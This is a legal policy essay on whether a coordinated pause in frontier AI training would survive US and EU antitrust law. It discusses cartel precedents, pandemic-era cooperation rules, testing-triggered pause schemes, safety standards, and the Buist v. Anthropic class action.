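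Duration also affects the penalty. In the French beef case, the EU's Court of First Instance (2006), its lower court, considered duration when it reviewed the fines. Under the formula the Commission used for the carmakers, the starting fine would be 24% of a year's relevant sales for a six-month halt and 96% for a five-year cartel. The halt's fine would be a quarter of the cartel's, even though the halt would be a tenth as long, because the formula adds a fixed 16% for deterrence.

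American courts set antitrust damages at three times what customers lost, so a shorter halt would usually mean a smaller award. Unless a court issued an emergency order, a six-month halt could end before the court ruled on whether to stop it, leaving the parties to argue only about money. In the coal case against BlackRock, the judge took about eight months just to decide whether most of the suit could proceed.

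### Who decides when a halt ends

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, as Felstead recalls. If the laboratories had made a contract on those terms, the halt would have expired after six months. Extending it would have required another agreement, which a plaintiff could have challenged separately.

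A fixed end date makes the harm easier to predict, but the danger may pass sooner or later than that date. In a six-month halt, laboratories that solved the problem in two months would still have to wait another four. If they hadn't solved it after six, they would have to resume anyway or renew the agreement. Amodei wants Congress to impose a 60- to 90-day wait, and an agency rather than the companies would decide whether to extend it.

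Ending the halt with a safety test ties it more closely to its purpose. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes safety thresholds in Amodei's proposed legislation that would work this way. Under a similar private agreement, the testers would decide when training resumed. But whoever wrote the test could prolong the halt by raising the threshold, and the testers could prolong it by working slowly.

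It also matters whether all the laboratories must pass before any may resume. Suppose each of four laboratories has a 70% chance of passing within six months, and their results are independent. If each may resume when it passes, a typical laboratory will probably be training again by then. If all four must pass first, the halt has only a 24% chance of being over by then, and a laboratory that had fallen behind could hold back the others by taking its time. The parties could set a date for the halt to end regardless of the results, but then a laboratory might resume work on a model that had failed.

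A temporary halt is hardest to defend if it lasts until the parties agree to end it. Members could meet every month, as the oil companies did in *Socony*, and vote on whether it was safe to resume. If resuming required a unanimous vote, one laboratory that was profiting from the halt could prolong it for the rest. Requiring unanimity to continue would let any laboratory end the halt, which would be better for competition but might make everyone less safe.

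Anthropic's own delay is also open-ended. The company will extend its six-week postponement if it isn't satisfied with its progress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, argues critically that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means and that no outsider can check the dates. Antitrust law lets a single company set its own timetable. If several laboratories agreed to wait until all of them were satisfied, they would resemble cement makers who decide among themselves when a slump is over.

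### Emergency cooperation in the pandemic

Competition authorities relaxed their approach for a temporary emergency in 2020. The European Commission's *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020), issued on 8 April, dealt with shortages of essential products, above all medicines and medical equipment, during the COVID-19 outbreak. A trade association could add up the industry's capacity, forecast shortages and ask each firm whether it could fill a gap, as long as the association did not pass one company's figures to another.

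Producers could go further and coordinate which factory made which medicine, although the Commission would normally consider that problematic. It set three conditions:

1. The cooperation had to be designed to increase output, and objectively necessary for doing so, in order to relieve or avoid a shortage.
2. It could last only as long as there was a risk of shortage, or in any event only during the outbreak.
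3. It could not go beyond what was strictly necessary.

Firms also had to keep records of their exchanges and agreements and show these to the Commission on request. Encouragement from a public authority counted in the firms' favour, and the Commission allowed cooperation that an authority had imperatively requested. It also offered "comfort letters" on particular projects. Agence Europe's *European Commission authorises ‘limited cooperation’ between companies for medicines useful during pandemic* reports that one went to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, for a project to prevent shortages in hospitals.

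Two weeks earlier, on 24 March, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had issued their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*. This was 11 days after President Trump declared a national emergency, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Designing an Effective Pandemic Response That Minimizes Lasting Harm to Competition*. The agencies accepted that businesses might need to combine production or distribution temporarily to supply goods that patients and communities could not otherwise get, but such efforts had to be "limited in duration and necessary".

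Firms that wanted more certainty could request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. These reviews usually take several months, but the agencies aimed to answer requests about public health and safety within seven days of receiving all the information. Applicants had to specify how long their plan would last and where it would apply. The department's assurance lasted one year, and firms could ask the department to renew it if they needed more time because of the pandemic.

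Neither the Commission nor the American agencies treated a short duration as enough, though a laboratory could cite their actions as proof that authorities adapt to emergencies. The Commission required an increase in output and warned that it would not tolerate firms that limited production to the detriment of consumers. The American agencies said they would still act against agreements that led to "decreased output, or reduced quality". A halt could easily meet the condition that cooperation be temporary, but it would reduce the supply of better models.

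The Commission accepted that making more of a scarce medicine might mean making less of something else. Laboratories could similarly say they were stopping training to free chips for customers who lacked computing power. That justification would fit the pandemic precedent better, but it would make the halt a response to a chip shortage rather than a way to prevent a catastrophe.

The Commission's response to the financial crisis shows that the temporary nature of an emergency does little by itself to justify private restraints on competition. The Commission was unsympathetic to such restraints among troubled firms, and the competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, promised "tough love", according to a column in Competition Policy International (2020). The recession was temporary, like the pandemic, but those firms wanted relief from competition, whereas the pandemic measures were meant to get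 more medicine to patients.

The pandemic procedures might still be useful for a halt. If a Justice Department letter covered only three months, the laboratories would have to justify any extension to an official instead of just voting for it. Private plaintiffs could still sue despite the letter.

### What a short halt could change permanently

Laboratories would have trouble arguing that a few months make no difference in their industry, and a plaintiff would probably quote Amodei in response. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

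A temporary halt could preserve the leader's advantage after training resumes. Suppose laboratory A has the best model, but B is improving faster and would overtake it in four months. A six-month halt postpones that to the tenth month. If customers who together spend $2 billion a year sign three-year contracts with A before then, A gains $6 billion of sales that might have gone to B. B can resume training on schedule, but it cannot compete for those customers until their contracts expire. The laboratories would then find it harder to rely on the Commission's tolerance for a limited period without competition, which applies only if later competition does not suffer.

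Firms outside the agreement could also gain. A September Mozilla report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If open-weight developers kept up the same pace, they would overtake the halted laboratories in the fifth month, although they might slow down without new frontier models to learn from.

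Customers could benefit from the new competition, so this outcome would not necessarily count against the halt as a restraint of trade. But it would weaken the safety justification. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

There is little evidence yet on how long such effects last. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, which suggests investors did not expect lasting damage from the six-week delay. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain some of the rise, and a share price doesn't measure what customers lost.

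How much customers lose from a delay also depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, a six-month halt would delay 14 points of improvement instead of 7. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, customers will lose more from even a short halt than we would estimate from today's figures.

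## Can a halt be defended as part of a wider safety agreement?

A shorter halt harms users less, but it is still an agreement between rivals to stop developing better models. The laboratories' lawyers could try to defend it by making it one clause of a larger safety agreement, because American and European courts are more lenient towards limits on competition that serve a lawful joint project. In the earlier example, two cement makers accept such a limit when they promise not to run competing research while they build a research kiln together. A halt would qualify for this leniency only if the laboratories were also working together on something else and the halt was necessary for that work.

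### Six pipe makers

In the 1890s six makers of cast-iron pipe in the American South and Midwest stopped competing for contracts. They reserved certain cities for particular firms and held private auctions among themselves to decide who would get many of the other contracts. The winner made the lowest offer to the customer, and the others submitted higher ones for show. Like the oil companies four decades later, they argued that their prices were reasonable and that competition had been ruinous.

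Judge William Howard Taft ruled against the pipe makers in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898). He started from older cases in which judges had enforced promises not to compete. A baker who sells his shop may promise not to open another across the street, because the buyer could otherwise lose the customers he has just paid for. Partners may promise not to compete with their own partnership. Taft called such restraints ancillary, because the parties had a lawful main purpose and the promise only protected it. The pipe makers' only purpose was to restrain competition. Taft would not ask whether their prices were fair, and he wrote that judges who tried to decide how much restraint is good for the public had "set sail on a sea of doubt".

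American courts still use Taft's distinction, and they now require an ancillary restraint to be reasonably necessary to the joint work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), an appliance dealer and a seller of building materials agreed to share a new building near Chicago, and each promised not to sell the other's goods there. Without those promises, they might not have wanted to be neighbours. Felstead quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote that where cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts, the Rule of Reason is the norm".

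The same distinction applies in modern industry. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a raw material for plastics, a total of €260 million for aligning their positions before they negotiated with sellers. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* contrasts this naked buyers' cartel with joint ventures whose members may need to agree on what they will pay for supplies, and argues that such ventures deserve the rule of reason even though they include an agreement on price.

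### What Europe means by necessary

In the European Union, an ancillary restriction falls outside Article 101(1), so the firms do not need an exemption, and the test is correspondingly strict. *MasterCard v Commission* (2014) concerned fees that a shop's bank paid to the cardholder's bank on each purchase. MasterCard argued that the fees were ancillary to its payment system. The Court of Justice held that they could be ancillary only if the system would be impossible without them, not merely harder to run or less profitable. MasterCard lost because it could operate without the fees. An ancillary restriction must also be proportionate.

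Suppose four laboratories set up a joint testing programme. It takes six months if they all keep training and four if they stop, because their engineers have more time for it. An American judge might accept that the halt is reasonably necessary to get results quickly, although a plaintiff would argue that the laboratories could hire more engineers instead. A European judge would find that the halt is not ancillary, because the programme works without it.

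### Why college football needed some joint rules

A halt would probably limit output, and *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is the leading example of an output limit that avoided the per se rule. The NCAA's television plan for 1982 to 1985 let two networks, ABC and CBS, show a limited number of college football games. A college could appear at most six times in two years and could not sell its games outside the plan. When a group of major football colleges negotiated their own deal with NBC, the NCAA threatened to discipline them, and the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued.

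Justice Stevens agreed that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se, but he made an exception because some restraints among competitors in this industry are "essential if the product is to be available at all". Colleges sell contests with one another, and they cannot hold one until they agree on the size of the field, the number of players and how rough the play may be. Felstead also lists judges' lack of experience with an arrangement as a ground for avoiding the per se rule. Other decisions support that ground, but Stevens expressly said he was not relying on it in this opinion.

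The NCAA still lost, because football does not need a common limit on broadcasts the way it needs common rules of play. The NCAA argued that the limit protected ticket sales. Stevens replied that this meant shielding live games from competition because they might not attract enough people otherwise. He also rejected the claim that the plan kept teams evenly matched.

Anthropic can train a frontier model without OpenAI's agreement, whereas no college can play football alone. The laboratories would therefore have to identify some other product that exists only if they agree on rules. A shared safety certificate might qualify, because a mark that every hospital recognizes needs a common test. The certificate would justify the rules of the test, but a ban on training would be more like the television limit, and the laboratories would have to explain separately what it added to the certificate.

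### Would preventing a catastrophe increase output?

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects it as an ancillary restraint (reported in Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*). If he is right, laboratories could agree to a halt without a special exemption.

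The claim about output has some merit. Antitrust law condemns output limits because they leave customers with less, and an accident would do the same if it destroyed data centres or led governments to ban frontier models. But a halt increases output in its own market only if the expected loss it prevents is larger than the loss it causes. Suppose AI services are worth $200 billion a year to users, and an accident would close the industry for three years, a loss of $600 billion. A halt that cuts the chance of the accident by 0.2 percentage points, as in the earlier example, preserves $1.2 billion of services on average but costs users $10 billion. It would have to cut the chance by about 1.7 points, more than eight times as much, to increase output.

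Lawrence's claim is easier to defend if output means the output of the whole economy. The same halt then saves $20 billion on average, because the accident would do $10 trillion of damage. American courts are wary of counting benefits in other markets. In *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), regional supermarket chains that divided up territories said this helped them compete with the national chains. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress may sacrifice competition in one part of the economy for more competition in another. A judge who followed *Topco* would probably not let laboratories give up competition in AI to protect output in farming or banking.

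A crisis cartel could also use Lawrence's reasoning. The cement makers could predict that without their cap two firms would go bankrupt, and that builders would then be short of cement for years. *Socony* leaves little room for such predictions in a price-fixing case. The laboratories could argue that a catastrophe is far worse than a bankruptcy, but a court would hear evidence about it only if it had already decided not to apply the per se rule.

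### What would the halt be ancillary to?

Even if a halt increased output, that would not make it ancillary. A restraint must be attached to a main activity to be ancillary, and the laboratories could cite a few possible main activities.

Joint testing is the most obvious wider safety agreement that a halt could be part of. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. Felstead cites the exercise as a model for deeper cooperation, but it also weakens the case for a halt, because both companies ran the tests without either agreeing to stop training. Testing unreleased models would need more trust between them, which might justify confidentiality rules but hardly a ban on new training runs.

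A narrower restraint, under which a developer freezes only the model being tested, would fit the testing much better. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators examined before its release differed from the one OpenAI deployed. Test results are of little use if the developer keeps changing the model. A developer's promise to freeze its model during a three-week test would therefore be reasonably necessary to the test, but a promise by three other laboratories to freeze their own models would not.

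Joint safety research is another candidate for the wider agreement. Some safety techniques also make models more capable. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge this of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. A laboratory might refuse to share a new technique if a rival could immediately use it to build a stronger product. A promise to use shared techniques only for safety during the project would protect the joint research, much as the baker's promise protects the buyer. Each laboratory would remain free to train new models by its own methods.

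Laboratories that signed nothing except a promise to stop training would be in the same position as Taft's pipe makers. They could say that their main activity was preventing a catastrophe, but that is a purpose, not something they would be doing together. Adding a small joint project would not help much. Suppose each of four laboratories pays $10 million into a joint research centre and, under the same contract, cancels $8 billion of training. A judge would probably find the research centre ancillary to the halt.

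Loupia also cites John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who would treat a slowdown as a by-product of joint safety protocols. The laboratories would agree on which tests a model must pass, but not on how fast to develop it. If the tests took two months, progress would slow by roughly that much. This argument has a better chance than Lawrence's version because the laboratories could point to real joint work. But if their emails showed that they had chosen a test because it was slow, a plaintiff would argue that they had agreed on the pace.

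### Four ways to pause when a test fails

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme is the most developed attempt to attach a pause to safety work. A failed test triggers the pause, so the pause could at least be ancillary to the testing. But the scheme's scope is wide. The developer whose model failed and its rivals would pause training and release, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing related research.

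If laboratories restricted access to models that customers were already using, they could no longer argue that they were limiting only training. For example, if laboratory A's unreleased model failed a test on biological weapons and the agreement required laboratory B to withdraw a similar product from 10 million paying users, B would be limiting its present sales by agreement with a competitor.

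The scheme comes in four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

1. **Voluntary pausing.** Developers publish their test results, and each decides for itself whether to pause and when to resume. Felstead sees little risk. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that similar conduct by rivals is not enough to show an agreement.
2. **Pausing agreement.** Developers sign a contract, hire a third party to run the tests, watch one another for cheating and enforce the pause with financial penalties. They decide together when to resume. Felstead finds a considerable risk of per se condemnation.
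3. **Mutual auditor.** Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests, tells the others about a failure and gives permission to resume. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests could support an argument for the rule of reason, by analogy with industries that need joint rules.
4. **Pausing requirements.** A law obliges developers to test and to pause, and a regulator decides when they may resume. Developers who obey it do not violate antitrust law.

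Alaga and Schuett, who say that they are not antitrust experts, suggest that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem. They mention, as one possibility, making pausing a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This seems too optimistic, because the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* also dealt separately with one company and were still found to have conspired. The evidence of a common plan would be stronger for a pause, because each written contract would require one developer to stop when another's model fails.

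A mutual auditor would solve one problem with a pausing agreement, in which members would vote on when to resume. Alaga and Schuett accept that such a vote may raise antitrust concerns, whereas an auditor has no models to sell. They also recognize that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, or that one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up, and they propose transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. Those safeguards would make a dishonest trigger harder to hide, but an honest one would still stop a rival whose own model might be safe.

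### The cost of a credible promise

In Felstead's analysis, a stronger commitment to a pause makes it more likely to hold, but it also raises the legal risk until a law replaces the contract. He points out in his June 2026 essay that the clauses that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. A plaintiff in a parallel conduct case may spend years looking for proof of a deal, while one challenging a pause agreement could ask for the contract, the notices of failed tests, the inspectors' reports and any penalty invoices.

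A penalty large enough to enforce a halt would be hard to present as a minor detail of a testing programme. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer might break its promise and pay the penalty, so they suggest large penalties tied to revenue. In the earlier example of two laboratories, one that raced in secret while the other stopped would earn $14 billion instead of $12 billion. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion if detection were certain, or $4 billion if the chance of detection were only 50%.

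The laboratories could remove the penalties and inspections to look less like a cartel, but then each would have less reason to trust the others. An agreement nobody trusted would be harder to defend as reasonably necessary to safety, because it might not make anyone safer. The laboratories would also still have an agreement, as the oil companies in *Socony* did without a signed contract or a known penalty.

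Felstead points to a commitment of this kind in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting the other developer presumably needs that developer's consent, and Felstead thinks the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit output. He adds that the charter has no measurable test for when the promise applies.

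Unlike a halt, the clause comes with a joint activity, an advantage Felstead does not discuss. If OpenAI's researchers really joined the other project, their promise not to run a competing one would resemble Taft's example of partners. That would help only if combining two leading laboratories was itself lawful, and regulators would have good reason to doubt it.

### A standard instead of a stop

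Competitors often write safety standards together, and courts usually judge these standards under the rule of reason. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court said that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain types of products. The Court tolerated such agreements because a good standard can help buyers and encourage competition.

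The case involved a standards vote that one side had packed. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and in 1980 it proposed that the code allow it. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel makers' conduct as protected lobbying.

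Under *Allied Tube*, private safety standards deserve favourable treatment when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps members from using them to stifle competition. A laboratory could draft a safety agreement to meet those conditions. Independent experts would write the test, outsiders could see and challenge it, and a developer of open models could pass it on the same terms as OpenAI. If a model failed, its developer would hold it back, but other developers would not have to hold back theirs. Felstead thinks most forms of safety cooperation short of a pause, such as joint testing and incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge.

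A standard could still act as a halt if it sets a threshold that no model can reach for a year, because every developer would then stop for that year. A court might accept the threshold as a demanding standard if the experts chose it on the evidence, but it would be a disguised halt if the laboratories chose it after discussing how long they would like to pause. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University, drew a similar boundary in a 2026 comment to the antitrust agencies. It called AI collaboration potentially "affirmatively procompetitive" but listed output restriction and the suppression of innovation among the harms to look for.

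The professional code that Cullen O'Keefe discusses in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* would bind engineers instead of companies, but it has the same weakness as a strict standard. A rule such as "do not deceive your testers" limits how engineers work, but "do not train a model above this size" directly affects output, which O'Keefe's own conditions rule out. Having a professional code also did not protect the engineers in *Professional Engineers*, who lost their case.

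### What the research act covers

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a contract to carry out a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason and may not condemn it as illegal per se. The act covers experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Firms that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit any damages to what customers actually lost, rather than three times that loss, and can sometimes recover their legal fees. In the lower of the earlier estimates, a six-month delay cost users $1.8 billion, so protection under the act would reduce the possible award from $5.4 billion to $1.8 billion.

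Joint safety tests would probably qualify under the act, but a halt probably would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets, distributes or provides a product. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, reads this as excluding agreements that limit output, and his longer paper gives the same reason why the act may not cover pauses. That reading is open to some doubt if the halt stops only training, because a laboratory that is still training a model is not yet providing it to anyone.

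Another exclusion more clearly rules out protection for a promise to stop all frontier training. The act does not protect an agreement that restricts a member's participation in other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably required to stop someone misusing the venture's confidential information or results. The promise to use shared techniques only for safety might fit that exception, but a halt on all frontier training restricts much more than is needed to protect that information.

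The act also protects organizations that develop standards through open and balanced procedures. Felstead suggests exploring whether a mutual auditor could count as one. But the protection does not extend to the companies that take part in such an organization, so the laboratories could still be sued even if the auditor were protected.

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also supports a bill drafted by the Law Reform Institute, which would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". The bill would protect a laboratory that warned its rivals about a dangerous capability. It is less clear that a promise to stop training counts as information or assistance, so the bill might not protect rivals that agreed on a response to the warning.

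The EU equivalent is a regulation that exempts some joint research in advance. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the leading laboratories together would almost certainly exceed that.

### From shared results to a joint stop

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing law offers only partial protection, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to keep their decisions independent. The designs below are ordered from most to least independent. The first four would do less to slow a race, and the last three would be progressively harder to defend as ancillary to any wider agreement.

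| Design | Likely test in the United States | Likely test in the European Union | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories share safety test results | Rule of reason | Proof of effects, unless the results reveal commercial plans | Rivals may learn how close each next model is to release |
| Laboratories run joint tests or safety research and keep separate timetables | Rule of reason, with possible protection under the research act | Proof of effects | A laboratory can fail a test and carry on training |
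| A developer freezes its own model during a joint test | Rule of reason, as an ancillary restraint | Outside Article 101(1) if the test is impossible without the freeze | It covers one model for a few weeks |
| Independent experts set a standard, and each laboratory holds back only its own failing models | Rule of reason if the process is open and fair | Proof of effects is possible, with a public-interest defense under *Wouters* | Established laboratories may influence the test to exclude newcomers |
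| A mutual auditor pauses every similar model when one fails | Uncertain: some argument for the rule of reason, with a real risk of the per se rule | Probably a restriction by object | A laboratory with a safe model must stop because a rival's model failed |
| Laboratories sign a pausing agreement with penalties and vote on when to resume | Serious risk of the per se rule | Restriction by object | The contract proves the agreement, and the members control how long it lasts |
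| All leading laboratories stop frontier training under a binding contract | Per se rule, unless the court treats training as only an input | Restriction by object, with an exemption unlikely | The halt is the whole agreement, so it is ancillary to nothing |

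## How have enforcers and the first lawsuit treated the safety motive?

The first lawsuit over an AI slowdown relies on public statements by executives of four companies about Amodei's September essay. The conduct it challenges is much looser than a written halt, with no contract, auditor or end date. Competition officials reacted to the same statements within days. Neither the plaintiffs nor the officials rely on the claim that the danger is invented.

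### An offer and three acceptances

On 18 September 2026, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind the Grok chatbot, in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

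The plaintiffs come from Florida and California (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes those subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, which they say Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted by posting approving replies the same day. In their words, the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The alleged confirmation came on 15 September, when OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs trace the agreement's beginnings to the employees' July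 statement. Stan notes that they cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings.

Much of the plaintiffs' case concerns the waiver. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs answer that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption, and that no agency has compelled the companies to do anything. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence that they meant to go ahead regardless.

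Both remarks have innocent readings. A company that asks for permission may be waiting for it before acting. In the sentence Huamani quotes, Altman wanted to begin "the work of providing this confidence", which OpenAI could do by testing its own models more thoroughly. If courts widely accepted the plaintiffs' argument, it would also give careful companies a reason not to ask whether a plan was legal.

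### Plaintiffs who share the fear

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful technology companies control its safety. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint, as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that rivals may not lawfully "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

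They also accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, and that the companies may lobby together for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object only to the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The subscribers' choice not to dispute the defendants' sincerity is sensible. Under *Socony* and *Professional Engineers*, a good motive does not make a naked restraint lawful, so the subscribers would gain little by trying to prove a bad one. The states suing BlackRock took on a harder task by alleging that the firms' environmental goals were a cover for profit. If the subscribers win this way, later defendants will also find it harder to rely on their own sincerity.

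The concession makes a deal harder to infer from similar delays at four companies, because a company that truly fears a catastrophe has its own reason to delay a model, whatever its rivals do. The plaintiffs could answer with the coal case, where Judge Kernodle treated a shared moral conviction as one sign of an agreement. But he was deciding only whether that suit could proceed, and a jury could still find that the four companies decided separately.

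### What did the companies agree to?

In most cases without a written contract, plaintiffs can show that rivals behaved alike but have no record of them discussing it. The subscribers, by contrast, have plenty of public statements, but those statements contain few promises.

To survive a motion to dismiss under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and praise for an essay may not be enough. A rival could welcome Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, for example, without agreeing to slow any training. The plaintiffs will need to say what each company promised to hold back, or at least show that all four understood they would hold back together. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* never exchanged promises either, but they received a letter that set out exact terms and then complied with them.

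Lehane's remark is the most useful evidence because it describes dealings between companies rather than opinions about an essay. But companies that have worked together for several weeks may have been comparing test results, which courts would probably judge under the rule of reason. John Bergmayer argues that a slowdown can be a by-product of joint safety protocols. His argument would help the defendants here because it focuses on what the companies agreed to do rather than how they described their intentions. By the same reasoning, calling an agreement a safety protocol would not make it lawful if all it did was fix a common delay.

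If the case gets past a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand emails and meeting notes from those weeks, which could matter more than anything in the complaint. A message proposing that nobody start a large training run before January would supply the missing evidence of a promise, while technical test reports would support the companies' account.

### Six days of harm

*Socony* was a criminal prosecution, and its footnote 59 says that a price-fixing conspiracy is illegal even before anyone acts on it. A private plaintiff seeking triple damages under the Clayton Act of 1914 must also prove that the violation injured them in their "business or property". Since *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court has required that this injury come from the loss of competition.

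The alleged agreement was six days old when the subscribers sued. At the earlier rate of 14 index points a year, they would have lost about 0.2 points of progress by then, even if progress had stopped completely. Their request for an injunction was easier to justify at that stage because the Clayton Act allows injunctions against threatened loss.

To prove damages, the plaintiffs will have to compare the models they got with the models they would have got without an agreement. Suppose that a better Claude arrives six weeks late, and that 20 million subscribers would each have valued it at $4 a month more than the old one. Each loses about $6, for a total of about $120 million, which a court would triple to about $360 million. But if Anthropic would have waited those six weeks anyway to improve its security, the alleged agreement caused none of the loss.

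Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks, and the delay became public after the plaintiffs had sued. The plaintiffs could describe the delay as the companies carrying out their agreement. Anthropic could answer that it set its own dates, which the plaintiffs concede it is allowed to do. The companies may add that most people subscribe by the month and can cancel if they are disappointed. The point about cancelling would be stronger if only one company had slowed down, since a subscriber who leaves Claude for ChatGPT gains nothing if both are late.

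### SpaceXAI tries to leave

In the first reported dispute in the case, SpaceXAI sought to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, a private alternative to court that many companies require in their terms of service. On 27 October the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026).

Arbitration terms usually make each customer bring a claim alone. In the example above, a subscriber's claim is worth $18 after tripling, while an economist who could estimate the value of a missing model might charge hundreds of thousands of dollars. Few people would bring that claim outside a class action. The Supreme Court enforced such terms in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), even though proving the antitrust claim would have cost each merchant more than it could win.

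A ruling in a separate case may encourage the subscribers. Devin Rose had sued over automatic renewals of his $30-a-month SuperGrok subscription. On 22 October Judge Noël Wise of the same federal court refused to send his case to arbitration because the sign-up page he used in March 2025 had not displayed the terms conspicuously enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). The decision does not bind other judges, and it depends on that one page. People who signed up later, or through an app, may have seen something different.

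By 16 November, the judge in *Buist* had denied SpaceXAI's request to sever the claims against it (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Published reports up to that date mention no ruling on whether the companies made an agreement or how much legal weight a safety motive carries.

Defeating a company's procedural objections is also weak evidence of who will win. In another California case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge refused to order arbitration but threw out their antitrust claim.

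### Four officials on an exemption

Two current and two former heads of the US competition agencies commented in the week or so after the essay. Mondaq collected their remarks, which differ more than they first appear to.

- **Lina Khan**, a former FTC chair, wrote on 14 September that existing law can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and contains no exemption for AI.
- **Andrew Ferguson**, the current FTC chairman, told an audience in Washington that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Reuters reported this on 15 September. A moat, in business slang, is a barrier that keeps competitors out.
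- **Jonathan Kanter**, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in a podcast published on 19 September that AI companies need not coordinate to make safe products. He added that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" is already legal.
- **Stanley Woodward**, who runs the division now, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation. He said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The report of his remarks dates from 21 September.

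All four doubt that the companies need an exemption, but that doubt could mean either that the proposed conduct is legal or that it should stay illegal. Kanter considers safety research legal and thinks anything resembling a cartel should stay illegal. Woodward offered a conversation but did not say what he would conclude from it. None of them said that rivals may agree to train more slowly, so a laboratory that cited these remarks to defend a halt would be overstating them.

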